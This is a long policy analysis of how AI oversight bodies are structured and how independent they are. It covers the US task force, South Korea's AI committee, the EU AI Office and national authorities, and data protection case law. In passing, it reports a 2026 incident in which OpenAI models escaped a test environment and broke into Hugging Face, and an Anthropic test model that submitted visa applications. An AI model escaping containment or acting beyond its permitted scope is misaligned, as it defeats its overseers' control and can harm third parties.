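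*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders told companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but the first meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The force builds on a voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September and that Trump has called "morally binding". This fits the administration's general approach. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) notes that Vance prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

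A company that ignored the force would therefore have more to fear from the powers the force's members hold in their regular jobs than from the force itself. Ferguson's commission can investigate companies and take them to court under consumer protection and competition law. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss commissioners at will. The force has no such regulatory powers of its own, but it can rely on the commission's for as long as the president wants the commission to cooperate.

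### Should a politician be in the chair?

A political chair is useful mainly because AI policy involves many ministries that do not take orders from one another. A president who chairs the council can order the defence and health ministries to share computing resources, which a professor could only recommend. The chair's presence also gives other ministers a reason to attend and to send senior staff. A council that helps plan the next year's research projects, as South Korea's does, can do more for a safety institute than one that only publishes reports.

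This authority belongs to the chair personally, but a president has little time for any single committee, so deputies do most of the work, and they have careers of their own. In South Korea, President Lee's decree designed the full-time vice-chair post for someone from the private sector. The vice-chair left in May 2026 to run in a by-election, and the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, took over the post while remaining minister. At the end of August, Lee gave it to Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential chief secretary for AI, as MLex's *South Korean president fills two vacant AI policy posts, creates third* (2026) reports.

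The more serious objection is that the politicians who chair these councils usually want AI to grow quickly, and have promised voters that it will. The South Korean committee's own account of its first year suggests how this affects its priorities. Its action plan has 99 tasks and 326 recommendations and aims to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. Money Today's *What has President Lee Jae-myung's direct National AI Strategy Committee accomplished* (2026) describes the work of its ten divisions, which ranges from data centres and humanoid robots to a platform for citizens' complaints. The items closest to oversight are a consultation body on global AI governance and a system for setting standards. None of these items concerns testing advanced models or enforcing the law against companies. The account is good evidence of what the committee wants public credit for, but weak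 evidence of neglect, because a report for an anniversary naturally dwells on popular achievements and other South Korean bodies have safety tasks.

CSET's English translation of South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) gives the act's purpose as protecting human rights and dignity "while strengthening national competitiveness". The president's committee has to balance these aims, which conflict whenever a safeguard is expensive. Critics disagree about which aim will lose. In *통합적 접근의 명암*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, Kim and Omar (2025) note that South Korea has combined strategy, industrial promotion and regulation in one law. They praise the promotion but fear that badly designed regulation will undermine it. People who worry about safety would expect the promotion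 to undermine the regulation instead.

A council without a political chair can also promote AI. The American advisory committee consisted of outside experts, but it described its mandate as supporting "continued U.S. leadership" in AI. Replacing a politician with a professor would not by itself make a council an overseer if its founding act tasked it with helping the industry.

The conflict is tolerable in a council that only coordinates, because a ministry that promotes AI needs coordinating too. It becomes a problem when the same people decide whether to investigate a company or how much money the safety institute will get. In the summer of 2026, the South Korean minister responsible for enforcing the AI Basic Act also ran the committee that was trying to make the country's AI companies world leaders. Article 9 of the act, in the amended text from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026),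 addresses conflicts of interest through the exclusion and recusal of committee members. Recusal works when a member's company would benefit from a particular decision, but it does little about a minister whose two jobs conflict every day. Separating those jobs would mean moving enforcement out of the ministry.

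## Who enforces AI laws, and how independent are they?

The European Union separates enforcing AI law from promoting AI more clearly than South Korea does, but the separation is far from complete. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models such as those behind ChatGPT. National authorities in the 27 member states supervise most other AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The act sets independence requirements for the national authorities but none specifically for the AI Office.

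### The two levels

EU and national authorities can oversee the same product. If a Dutch company builds recruitment software on an American developer's model, the EU's AI Office checks whether the developer meets its duties for the model, and a Dutch market surveillance authority checks whether the finished software meets the rules for high-risk systems.

The AI Office has one legal basis for its existence and another for its powers. The European Commission created the office on its own authority through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024), half a year before the AI Act entered into force. A leaked draft had left open how much autonomy the office would have, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission to establish European AI Office for EU AI Act enforcement*. The final decision made it part of the Commission's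 department for digital policy. The office works under that department's annual management plan, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *European Commission to Establish AI Office*. Its position is much like that of the British institute when it was a directorate of a ministry.

The AI Office's powers come from the AI Act, which gives them to the Commission. The definition in Article 3, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 75*, treats any reference to the AI Office as a reference to the Commission. Article 88 requires the Commission to entrust the supervision of general-purpose models to the office, but preserves the Commission's right to organise itself. The Commission could therefore split or merge the office with a new decision, but only an amendment to the act could remove the office's tasks.

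The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the EU's AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved oversight of some AI systems from national authorities to the AI Office. Its new version of Article 75 makes the office solely responsible for a system based on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. RGPD's *Article 75* lists exceptions, including systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. According to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 75*, the office also has powers over AI on the largest online platforms and search engines. A national authority that suspects an infringement there can ask the office to assess it.

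The new rule clearly covers ChatGPT, since OpenAI develops both the model and the chatbot. The change makes practical sense, because 27 national authorities would otherwise each need the expertise to examine the same chatbot. But it also puts some of the most widely used AI products now under a Commission department instead of authorities that the act requires to be independent.

### What Article 70 requires

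National authorities must "exercise their powers independently, impartially and without bias", according to the European Commission's *Article 70*. Members of these authorities must refrain from anything incompatible with their duties. Each state must give its authorities enough money, equipment and permanent staff, including people who understand AI, cybersecurity, data protection and fundamental rights. The state must review these needs every year and report to the Commission on money and staff every two years. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, which can make recommendations. The Digital Omnibus did not change these requirements, only a paragraph on the advice that authorities give to companies.

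Article 70 covers how an authority uses its powers but includes little about how a state must set it up. It does not require a fixed term for the authority's head, protection against removal or a separate budget. It also does not expressly forbid a minister from giving the authority instructions, although an order to spare a particular company would be hard to reconcile with impartiality.

In 2025, a Hungarian government decree made the Minister for Enterprise Development the country's market surveillance authority under the AI Act. A minister cannot be independent of the government. If Hungary's choice is lawful, then the independence requirement in Article 70 only obliges authorities to treat companies fairly, and the government may do the job itself. The text gives some support to this reading, because the stated purpose of the independence is to safeguard the "objectivity" of the authorities'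 work. The history of market surveillance also supports it. The concept comes from EU product safety law, where many of the authorities that check goods such as toys and lifts are ordinary government departments.

On the other hand, if "independently" meant the same as "impartially" and "without bias", it would add little to them. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, urged states to take the word seriously in a June 2024 letter titled *Need for independent national market surveillance authorities under the AI Act*. The Commission could start an infringement procedure against a state whose authority it considers too dependent, and the EU's Court of Justice would then have to settle what the word means.

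### The stricter rule for police, borders and courts

Article 74(8) covers high-risk AI used in law enforcement, migration and border control, the administration of justice, and democratic processes, as well as biometric systems used for these purposes. For these uses, a state can designate either its data protection authority or another authority under the conditions for data protection authorities in a 2016 EU directive on police data.

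Those conditions fill most of the gaps in Article 70. The authority must act with complete independence and may not seek or take instructions from anyone. It chooses its own staff and has a separate public budget. Its members serve for at least four years, and a state can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the requirements of the post. Courts have needed several rulings to establish what "complete independence" means in practice for data protection authorities.

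The stricter rule makes sense because in these areas the state itself uses the AI. An interior ministry that buys face recognition software for the police might otherwise answer to an authority in the same government, and a person the software misidentifies may be in custody or facing deportation. Similarly, the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority, supervises EU institutions such as the Commission when they use AI, and can fine them.

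The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, recommended that states choose its members to oversee the Article 74(8) systems. gdpr.blog.hu's *Responsible authorities for the enforcement of the AI Act on national level* (2024) reports that the board also asked states to consider them for further systems. The board had an interest in this advice, since it was recommending its own members for new work. But these authorities already meet the conditions, and any other body would need new legislation to meet them.

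### National choices

The table compares seven countries. It is based mainly on an overview last updated on 17 June 2026 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks and runs a guide to the act.

| Country | Instrument | Main market surveillance authority | Relation to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Decree of 2023; AI bill pending in June 2026 | AESIA, a new AI agency | Attached to the digital ministry |
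| Italy | Act of 2025 | National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) | Answers to the prime minister |
| Germany | Act of July 2026 | Bundesnetzagentur, the network regulator | Federal agency under the economics ministry |
| Ireland | Ministerial regulations of 2025 | 15 existing bodies | Mostly regulators for single sectors |
| Finland | Act in force since January 2026 | Several existing bodies | Mostly agencies for single sectors |
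| Hungary | Government decree of 2025 | Minister for Enterprise Development | Member of the government |
| Poland | Bill, passed by the lower house in June 2026 | A new commission on AI development and safety | New body |

Spain created its agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the AI Act became law. The agency has its own legal personality and the title "autonomous", but its statute makes the secretary of state for digitalisation and AI its president. That official also runs the government's programmes to spread AI through the economy. The Spanish bill would allow this close link with a ministry in the oversight of ordinary products. For the sensitive areas in Article 74(8), including policing and the courts, it would rely on more independent bodies: the data protection agency, the council that governs the judiciary, and the central electoral board.

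Italy's Law 132/2025 named two agencies. The National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) supervises the market, and the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) is the notifying authority, which approves and monitors the bodies that certify some high-risk systems. The choice has drawn objections because both are government agencies. The prime minister appoints and can dismiss the head of ACN, AgID works under the prime minister's office, and the law also makes AgID responsible for promoting AI. The Italian data protection authority had offered to take on the role in March 2024, citing its independence. In November 2024, the European Commission's opinion on the bill reminded Italy of the level of independence that Article 74(8) of the EU AI Act requires.

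Defenders of the law reply that Article 70 requires an authority to act independently, which a government agency can do, but not to be an "independent authority" under Italian administrative law. They also regard AI as a matter of national security and economic strategy, which a government should not hand over to a body outside its control. This answer is reasonable for recruitment software or exam proctoring, but it fails for police and border systems, where Article 74(8) excludes government control. Law 132 left the data protection authority's existing powers in place but did not make it the market surveillance authority for those systems.

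Germany took longer and chose one large existing regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The country's implementing act, the KI-MIG, took effect on 29 July 2026, according to Techkoll's *Tysk lag om AI-förordningen gäller från 29 juli, Bundesnetzagentur får central roll* (2026). The agency already regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways, so it has experience of disputes with powerful companies. In TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies welcomed the decision to concentrate supervision at the Bundesnetzagentur and asked the government to build up capacity quickly. The association's members have a commercial interest in AI testing, but small companies would probably also prefer one authority to sixteen state ones.

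The German government's draft planned an independent chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur for the Article 74(8) systems. This uses the article's second option, an authority that is not a data protection authority but meets the same conditions. The German data protection authorities objected that the job should be theirs. The legal difficulty is that a chamber can be free from instructions but still depend on the agency around it for staff, money and technical advice. In a relevant 2021 precedent, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany had left the Bundesnetzagentur too little independence in energy regulation, and Germany had to change the law. The same agency can therefore be under ministerial direction for one task and free of it for another, but it may take a court case to secure that independence.

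Ireland divided enforcement among 15 existing bodies, with the enterprise minister as the single point of contact for the Commission and other member states. It did this through ministerial regulations, which a later minister can amend without a new act. The government planned to open a national AI Office by 2 August 2026 to coordinate the 15 bodies and take over as the point of contact. A bill outlined in early 2026 would give the office its own statutory basis. The regulators vary in independence. The data protection and financial regulators have strong guarantees of independence under EU law, while others have whatever guarantees their own acts provide.

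Countries usually spread AI enforcement across several regulators. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) maps 72 bodies in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, and classes two thirds of the 30 countries as relying on several existing regulators and about a quarter as concentrating enforcement in one. The distinction is not always clear. The Netherlands, for instance, is classed as centralised, although a Dutch draft law of April 2026 would share the work among ten authorities. Spreading enforcement has mixed effects on independence. A minister who wants to protect a company would have to influence several regulators, but each may have only a few people who understand AI and may be reluctant to take on a large developer.

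### How many states have authorities?

States had to designate both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority by 2 August 2025. Most were behind schedule a week before the deadline, according to *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of the designations. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had designated both, twelve that had designated one or published plans, and six that had done neither. Germany's act raised the number with both to at least ten, so most states may still have lacked one or both authorities more than a year after the deadline.

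The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted even fewer in March 2026, finding eight single points of contact on the Commission's list. The April version of the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of the eight, including Spain's, as awaiting final adoption at home. Such lists lag behind national law, which can itself look more complete than it is. The institute counts Denmark among the nine because a Danish act designated authorities from August 2025. Yet in August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had still not appointed a national supervisor and that people had nowhere to complain. This may be because the act covered only some of the rules then in force.

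By contrast, all 27 states had named the bodies that protect fundamental rights under the act, such as ombudsmen and equality bodies. This was easier because the bodies already existed and states only had to list them.

The Digital Omnibus gave the late states more time in practice. It postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for those inside regulated products to 2 August 2028. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists the slow establishment of national governance among the problems the Omnibus addresses. The Omnibus did not extend the deadline for designating authorities, which had already passed. The bans on certain AI practices have applied since February 2025, but a company that breaks them in a state without an authority faces little risk of national enforcement.

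### Should the AI Office stay inside the Commission?

The main objection to the AI Office's position is that the commissioners it answers to also want a strong European AI industry and good trade relations. The commissioners make major decisions jointly. They finance AI infrastructure, negotiate trade agreements for the EU and enforce the AI Act, mostly against American companies. President Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American firms. A commissioner might therefore see a fine on an American developer as a risk to European carmakers' exports.

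The European AI Office was from the start part of an effort both to foster AI and to protect the public interest, according to *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (Munch, 2024). *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) describes the enforcement team the Commission presented in July 2026 as part of a "tech sovereignty" strategy that combines regulation with economic ambition. In November the office briefed the act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement and innovation work at the same meeting. Two days later the AI Board heard from the Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

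It is harder to establish whether these aims have weakened enforcement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times investigation based on more than 20 interviews. It found that fears about competitiveness had slowed the act's implementation, and that the commissioners had not decided whether to step up regulation, given the economic and geopolitical drawbacks. This is decent evidence of political pressure on AI policy, but much of it concerns decisions that an independent office could not have made either. Parliament and the member states postponed the high-risk rules, and they would also approve a separate agency's budget.

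The office's small staff could also explain a cautious start. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That is less than a fifth of the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no enforcement role. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 people by 2030, according to *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026).

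The law also has gaps. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the Commission could intervene. Brando Benifei, who steered the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai). Axel Voss, another member and an ally of the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and blamed the Commission's working methods. A more independent office with the same 36 people and legal powers would have had most of these problems.

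There are also good reasons to keep the office where it is. Since a 1958 judgment, EU case law has limited how much discretion the institutions can hand to a separate agency. The legislature could let such an agency fine companies, as the EU's financial markets authority can, but it would have to define the agency's powers narrowly, which is difficult for a technology that changes every few months. The Commission also enforces the Digital Services Act, which now covers ChatGPT as a very large search engine. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, wants the teams for the two laws to connect their risk assessments, which would be harder across two organisations.

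The best argument for the present arrangement is the Commission's record in competition law. It has fined American technology companies billions of euros while also being responsible for trade with the United States. The Commission is also well protected from pressure from member states, since the EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. France, Germany and Italy pushed for lighter rules on general-purpose models in 2023, partly to help European developers such as Mistral. A French or German authority would find it harder to ignore such wishes than the AI Office does.

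The office is protected from national governments but not from the commissioners. Their influence could make enforcement too lenient, and it could also make fines look politically motivated. If the Commission announces fines on American companies and investment in European ones in the same week, the US government can portray the fines as industrial policy, even when the case against the company is sound. The office would be more credible, both when it fines a company and when it doesn't, if it had a fixed-term director, a protected budget and a duty to publish its reasons for closing a case. The Commission could introduce some of these safeguards by amending its 2024 decision, though it could remove them the same way.

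By late November 2026 the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents had occurred, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. In an open letter supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, three civil society groups urged EU leaders to ensure that evaluations, fines and removal from the market follow where necessary. Four months of enforcement are too few to judge the office. A better test will be whether it ever takes one of these steps against a large American developer during a trade dispute.

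### One ministry for promotion and enforcement in South Korea

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT enforces the country's AI Basic Act and can impose modest fines under it. The ministry also drafts the national AI plan, funds research and computing, and helps companies adopt AI. In August 2025 it selected five teams to build national AI models with public support. One of them was LG AI Research, whose former head, Bae Kyung-hoon, had become science minister a few weeks earlier. The ministry therefore has to check whether companies it chose to support obey the law.

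The arrangement has advantages. The ministry's officials know the technology and the companies, a small developer has to deal with only one authority, and the country did not need to build a new regulator before the act took effect. But it also lets the ministry relax the law on its own. When the act came into force in January 2026, the ministry announced that it would not normally impose fines for at least the first year, to give companies time to adapt. The EU also gave companies more time, but to do so it had to pass an amending regulation, which the European Parliament debated and voted on in public.

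South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, which is separate from the ministry, also oversees some AI. In February 2025, it got the Chinese company DeepSeek to suspend new downloads of its chatbot over the company's handling of personal data. The commission can intervene when an AI system misuses personal data, but not when a model is dangerous for other reasons.

South Korea has ended a similar double role before. Until 2011, its science ministry both funded nuclear research and regulated nuclear safety. After the Fukushima accident in Japan that year, the country moved safety regulation to a new Nuclear Safety and Security Commission. This move required an act of the National Assembly.

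## What do data protection authorities show about independence written into law?

European data protection authorities have been required to act with "complete independence" since the 1990s, long before any government set up a body to oversee AI. A 1995 directive introduced the phrase without defining it. Several governments thought they could comply while keeping some control over their authorities. The European Commission disagreed, and the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided three cases on the question between 2010 and 2014. In its judgments, the court explained in detail how a government can influence a regulator without giving it orders.

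### Where the requirement comes from

Article 8(3) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 16(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union both require that independent authorities check compliance with data protection rules. Because both articles have treaty rank, ordinary EU law cannot remove this requirement, but neither defines "independent". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced the 1995 directive in 2018, sets out the details.

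*CHAPTER VI*, published by Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, reproduces the relevant articles. Article 51 requires each member state to have at least one independent authority. The next three articles contain the same main safeguards as the 2016 directive on police data: a ban on taking instructions, the authority's own staff and budget, terms of at least four years, and dismissal on only two grounds. Members may not hold incompatible jobs, and they alone direct the staff. A parliament, a government, a head of state or an independent body may appoint them, as long as the procedure is transparent. Article 54 requires each state to establish its authority by law, so a minister's announcement, which was enough to create most AI safety institutes, would not be enough.

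Article 52 also requires states to give the authority enough money and staff. This is harder to enforce than a ban on instructions, because "enough" is a matter of opinion. In a 2024 report on the authorities' work, FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, treated resource shortages as a question of independence, alongside outside influence.

### Germany: review by state governments

In Germany, state governments could review and overturn the decisions of the authorities that supervised companies' use of personal data. The commissioners who supervised public bodies answered only to parliaments. The European Commission objected to the government control over the company supervisors in 2005 and sued Germany in 2007.

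Germany argued in the CJEU's *Commission v Germany* (2010) that data protection authorities had to be independent only of the companies they supervised. In its view, review by a state government was not outside influence, because the administration was checking its own work. Germany also argued that democracy required a minister who answers to parliament to be able to correct the authorities, because they could interfere with the rights of citizens and companies.

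The Court started from the ordinary meaning of the words: a public body is normally independent if it can act without instructions or pressure. It read "complete" as also ruling out indirect influence from any source. The Court then compared the national authorities with the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU institutions and may not take instructions from anyone. Because both sets of rules rested on the same concept of independence, it gave the national authorities the same protection.

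The CJEU also reasoned that a government is poorly placed to review an authority's decisions neutrally. It may be a partner or customer of the company under investigation, want the company's database for tax collection or policing, or want to spare a large local employer. The Court accepted that the German governments only meant to keep the authorities within the law, and it did not look for actual interference. It held that the "mere risk" of political influence was enough to undermine the authorities' independence. An authority that knows how its reviewers tend to decide may adjust its decisions in advance, which the Court called "prior compliance". Even if it doesn't, people may suspect it of bias.

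The Court answered the concern about democracy by noting that parliaments keep a good deal of control. They can appoint the authority's leaders or let the government do so, define its powers and require it to report. The courts can also review what it does. The Court condemned control by governments but expressly accepted these forms of control by parliament. It is therefore misleading to summarise Germany's fault as too much parliamentary accountability, as Peers (2014), a scholar of EU law, does.

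### Austria: staff from the Chancellery

Austria's authority, the Datenschutzkommission, would have passed a simple test of freedom from instructions, because a statute already guaranteed this to its six members. In the CJEU's *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the Court found three other faults:

- The member who managed daily business was a federal official, in practice always one from the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department. A superior there supervised this official and influenced their promotion.
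- The authority's office staff were Chancellery officials too.
- The Chancellor had a right to information about every aspect of the authority's work at any time.

Austria answered each complaint. It said that the authority's own internal rules gave the management post to the federal official, and that the authority could change those rules. The staff took instructions only from the chairman and the managing member. The Chancellor's right to information carried no say over decisions and kept a link between an autonomous body and parliament. Germany joined the case on Austria's side, and both argued that the authority was independent enough to qualify as a court under EU law.

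The Court replied that freedom from instructions is essential but not enough. An official whose promotion depends on the Chancellery has a reason to please it even if nobody there mentions a case. The staff's ties to the Chancellery mattered because the authority's members had other jobs and relied heavily on the office, and because the authority also supervised the Chancellery. The Court objected to the right to information because it was unconditional and covered everything, so a narrower duty to report might have been acceptable.

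The CJEU was more flexible about funding. A state could include the authority in a ministry's budget, as long as the way it allocated staff and equipment left the authority completely independent. The GDPR later required a separate budget.

### Hungary: a reorganisation that ended a term

András Jóri became Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008, with a six-year term. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*, Jóri carried out high-profile investigations into the government's own use of data. The law allowed parliament to remove the supervisor only on narrow grounds and by a two-thirds majority. In 2011 parliament instead replaced the office with a new authority, and the transitional rules of a new constitution ended Jóri's term that December, almost three years early. On the prime minister's proposal,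 the president appointed Attila Péterfalvi to head the new authority for nine years.

In the CJEU case *Commission v Hungary* (2014), Hungary argued that independence protects an authority's decisions, not one person's job. It said that nobody had given Jóri instructions, that the law made the new authority independent, and that each state could choose its own institutional model. It added that Jóri had opposed the new model and had said they would not lead it.

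The Court agreed that a state may reorganise its authority, but held that it must let the incumbent finish the term. Otherwise every supervisor would work under threat of reorganisation and have a reason not to annoy the government. The old and new bodies had essentially the same tasks, and the new one had taken over the old one's files. It made no difference that Hungary had ended the term early through a provision in its constitution.

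The judgment came in April 2014, when less than six months of Jóri's original term remained. Privacy Laws & Business read it as implying that Jóri should be reinstated. But Hungary had warned that dismissing Péterfalvi early would repeat the breach, and the CJEU did not prescribe a remedy, so Péterfalvi stayed in office. A government that is willing to lose in court years later can therefore still remove a supervisor, although the ruling discourages this.

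### Four tests

The table compares the tests that follow from the rulings with the GDPR and with Article 70 of the AI Act.

| Test | Ruling | GDPR | AI Act, Article 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may give the authority instructions | Germany | Explicit ban | Authorities must act "independently", with no explicit ban |
| No supervision that invites anticipatory obedience | Germany and Austria | Freedom from direct and indirect influence | No explicit rule |
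| Staff answer to the authority alone | Austria | Explicit rule | Enough permanent, qualified staff |
| The head can finish the term, even in a reorganisation | Hungary | At least four years, dismissal on two grounds | No rule on terms |

A lawyer can apply most of these tests by reading the statute and the staff rules. The Commission does not have to prove that a minister ever interfered, which would often be impossible. However, an authority can pass all four tests and still be timid or short of money. The tests also allow a state to let its government choose the members.

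### Do the tests apply to AI authorities?

EU law requires AI authorities to meet similar conditions when they oversee the police, border, justice and election systems covered by Article 74(8) of the AI Act. Whether they must also meet them for ordinary products is an open question, because no article of the treaties or the Charter requires an independent AI authority.

The rulings relied little on the treaty guarantee. The CJEU decided the German case from the wording, purpose and structure of a directive. In the Austrian case it added that the requirement also follows from the Charter and the treaty. It defined independence by starting from what the term means for public bodies in general. The reasons for distrusting governments apply to AI at least as much as to databases, since governments buy AI systems, fund their developers and hope for national champions.

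Energy law provides further support. The 2021 ruling on the Bundesnetzagentur rested on EU energy directives, and no treaty article provides for independent energy regulators. According to a law firm's analysis, White & Case's *European Court of Justice on Independence of German Energy Regulator*, the Court still required "complete independence" from political bodies, including parliament, in the areas the directives reserve for the regulator. *The Independence of National Regulatory Authorities* (2021), a commentary on a Slovak case, examines whether EU law now has a general concept of independence for regulators. It finds that the Court has limited states' freedom to design regulators by quietly borrowing principles from its earlier case law.

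The opposing argument starts from what lawmakers left out of Article 70. The energy directives were much more explicit. The CJEU's Advocate General in the German energy case quoted the electricity directive, which required the regulator to be legally distinct from any other public or private entity and banned its managers from taking direct instructions. The EU's telecoms code, *Directive (EU) 2018/1972 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), allows a state to dismiss a regulator's head early only if they no longer meet conditions that national law set before the appointment. Lawmakers therefore knew how to write such protections, but in the AI Act they included them only for the systems in Article 74(8).

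In 2013 Spain merged several regulators and dismissed two members of the telecoms authority before their six-year terms ended. According to Osborne Clarke's *Spain*, the Court allowed the merger but not the dismissals, because the telecoms directives expressly protected the members. The result matches the Hungarian case, but here the Court relied on express wording that Article 70 does not contain.

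Comparison with the EU's own data protection supervisor helped the Commission in its case against Germany, but under the AI Act the same comparison would help governments. The EU-level counterpart is largely the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and would fail the Austrian test on staff. If national authorities needed only as much independence as the AI Office has, a ministry could serve as one.

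The CJEU has also accepted quite close links between governments and regulators. In *Judgment in Case C-378/19 President of the Slovak Republic* (2020), it held that a government's power to appoint and dismiss the head of the energy regulator did not in itself break EU law. Ministry representatives could also take part in some of the regulator's procedures, as long as Slovakia respected the regulator's independence.

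The Court would probably apply only some of the tests to AI authorities. "Independently" means little if a minister can order an authority to drop a case, so a ban on such orders seems likely. Requirements for a protected term of office and separate staff are harder to derive from that word alone. On this reading, Hungary's choice of a minister as its AI authority would be hard to defend, while a government agency like Italy's might meet the requirement if nobody interfered in its cases. States that want stronger guarantees can write them into their own laws.

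### Brazil: out of the Presidency

Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, gained independence in stages. Congress provided for an authority in the data protection act of 2018, but President Michel Temer vetoed that part because only the president may propose new federal bodies. That December, Temer created the ANPD within the Presidency by provisional measure, which has the force of law but lapses unless Congress converts it into an act. Congress converted the measure in 2019 but called the ANPD's place in the Presidency transitional and provided for a review within two years.

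The five directors of Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, had reasonable protection from the start. The Senate had to approve the president's nominees, who normally served four years, and the president could not dismiss them at will. But the authority depended on the Presidency for its administration while supervising how the federal government, including the Presidency, used personal data. This resembled the Austrian arrangement. Three of the first five directors had military backgrounds, which increased doubts about their independence from President Jair Bolsonaro's government.

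In 2022 President Jair Bolsonaro and Congress turned the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, into an autarchy, a public body with its own legal personality and assets. A provisional measure of September 2025, under President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, made it a regulatory agency like those for telecoms and electricity, with new posts for specialists. Brazil had a trade reason to do this, because the European Commission was deciding whether the country protected personal data well enough for European companies to send it there without extra safeguards, and an independent authority is one of the criteria.

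In July 2024, before it had agency status, the ANPD ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI. That December, the Senate passed an AI bill that would make the ANPD the coordinator of a national system of AI regulators. Sector regulators would keep their own fields, such as health or banking, and the ANPD would cover areas that no sector regulator oversees. Brazil would then not need another seven years to make a new AI body independent. However, the ANPD would have to learn about model testing and product safety while enforcing a 2025 law on protecting children online.

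### India: independence by declaration

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires the Data Protection Board to function as an independent body. The board is a separate legal person and can impose fines of up to ₹2.5 billion. But the central government appoints the chair and all the members for terms of only two years, and can reappoint them.

Critics have focused on these appointments. In 2018 an expert committee led by B. N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, proposed a stronger authority, with the Chief Justice of India or another senior judge on the panel that selected its members. The 2023 act contains no such safeguard. The rules of November 2025 set up selection committees that are led by senior civil servants and include outside experts, but the government still makes the appointments.

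The government is also one of the largest users of personal data in India, and the act lets it exempt its own agencies. A board member who rules against a ministry may within months need the government's approval for another term. Hungary similarly argued in its defence before the CJEU that if the threat of early removal compromised independence, so did the hope of reappointment. EU law permits reappointment but requires terms of at least four years, so the problem arises less often.

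The Indian act contains some protections. The government can remove a member only on listed grounds, such as a conviction or abuse of office, and only after a hearing. It cannot cut a member's pay during the term, and a tribunal hears appeals against the board's decisions. These rules would help a member during a dispute, but a government that dislikes a member can usually wait for the term to end.

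### The United Kingdom: from one commissioner to a board

Until 2026 a single official, the Information Commissioner, held all the legal powers of Britain's data protection regulator. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* created a body corporate, the Information Commission, to replace the office. According to the announcement *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, 2026), the Commission took over on 30 September 2026 with the same role and powers, and its members now share responsibility for decisions.

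Britain avoided Hungary's mistake by allowing its sitting commissioner, John Edwards, to serve out his term. The act made him the first chair of the new body from 20 August 2025, as a minister explained in the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Consequential Amendments and Transitional Provision) Regulations*, 2026). But Stan (2026), in *UK's top data and AI regulator quits in a historic first*, reports that Edwards resigned in June 2026 after admitting to "inappropriate" humour. He was the first commissioner to resign in the regulator's 40-year history.

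In the debate recorded on Parallel Parliament, a Liberal Democrat peer argued that replacing one independent commissioner with a commission whose members a minister largely appoints raises the risk of political interference. The government replied that a board is more independent because it spreads responsibility. Both arguments have some merit. With a board, a minister has to influence several people instead of one, and a scandal about one member no longer involves someone who holds all the regulator's powers. But a board protects the regulator only if the same minister does not appoint most of its members.

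The science ministry appointed seven non-executive members to the board of Britain's Information Commission in July 2026. Privacy Laws & Business' *IC Board members named as part of broader data policy planning* reports that they serve three years, which is less than the GDPR's minimum, and that their experience does not include data protection law. Because the terms are not staggered, all seven end in 2029, the year by which Britain must hold its next general election, so a new government could replace nearly the whole board at once.

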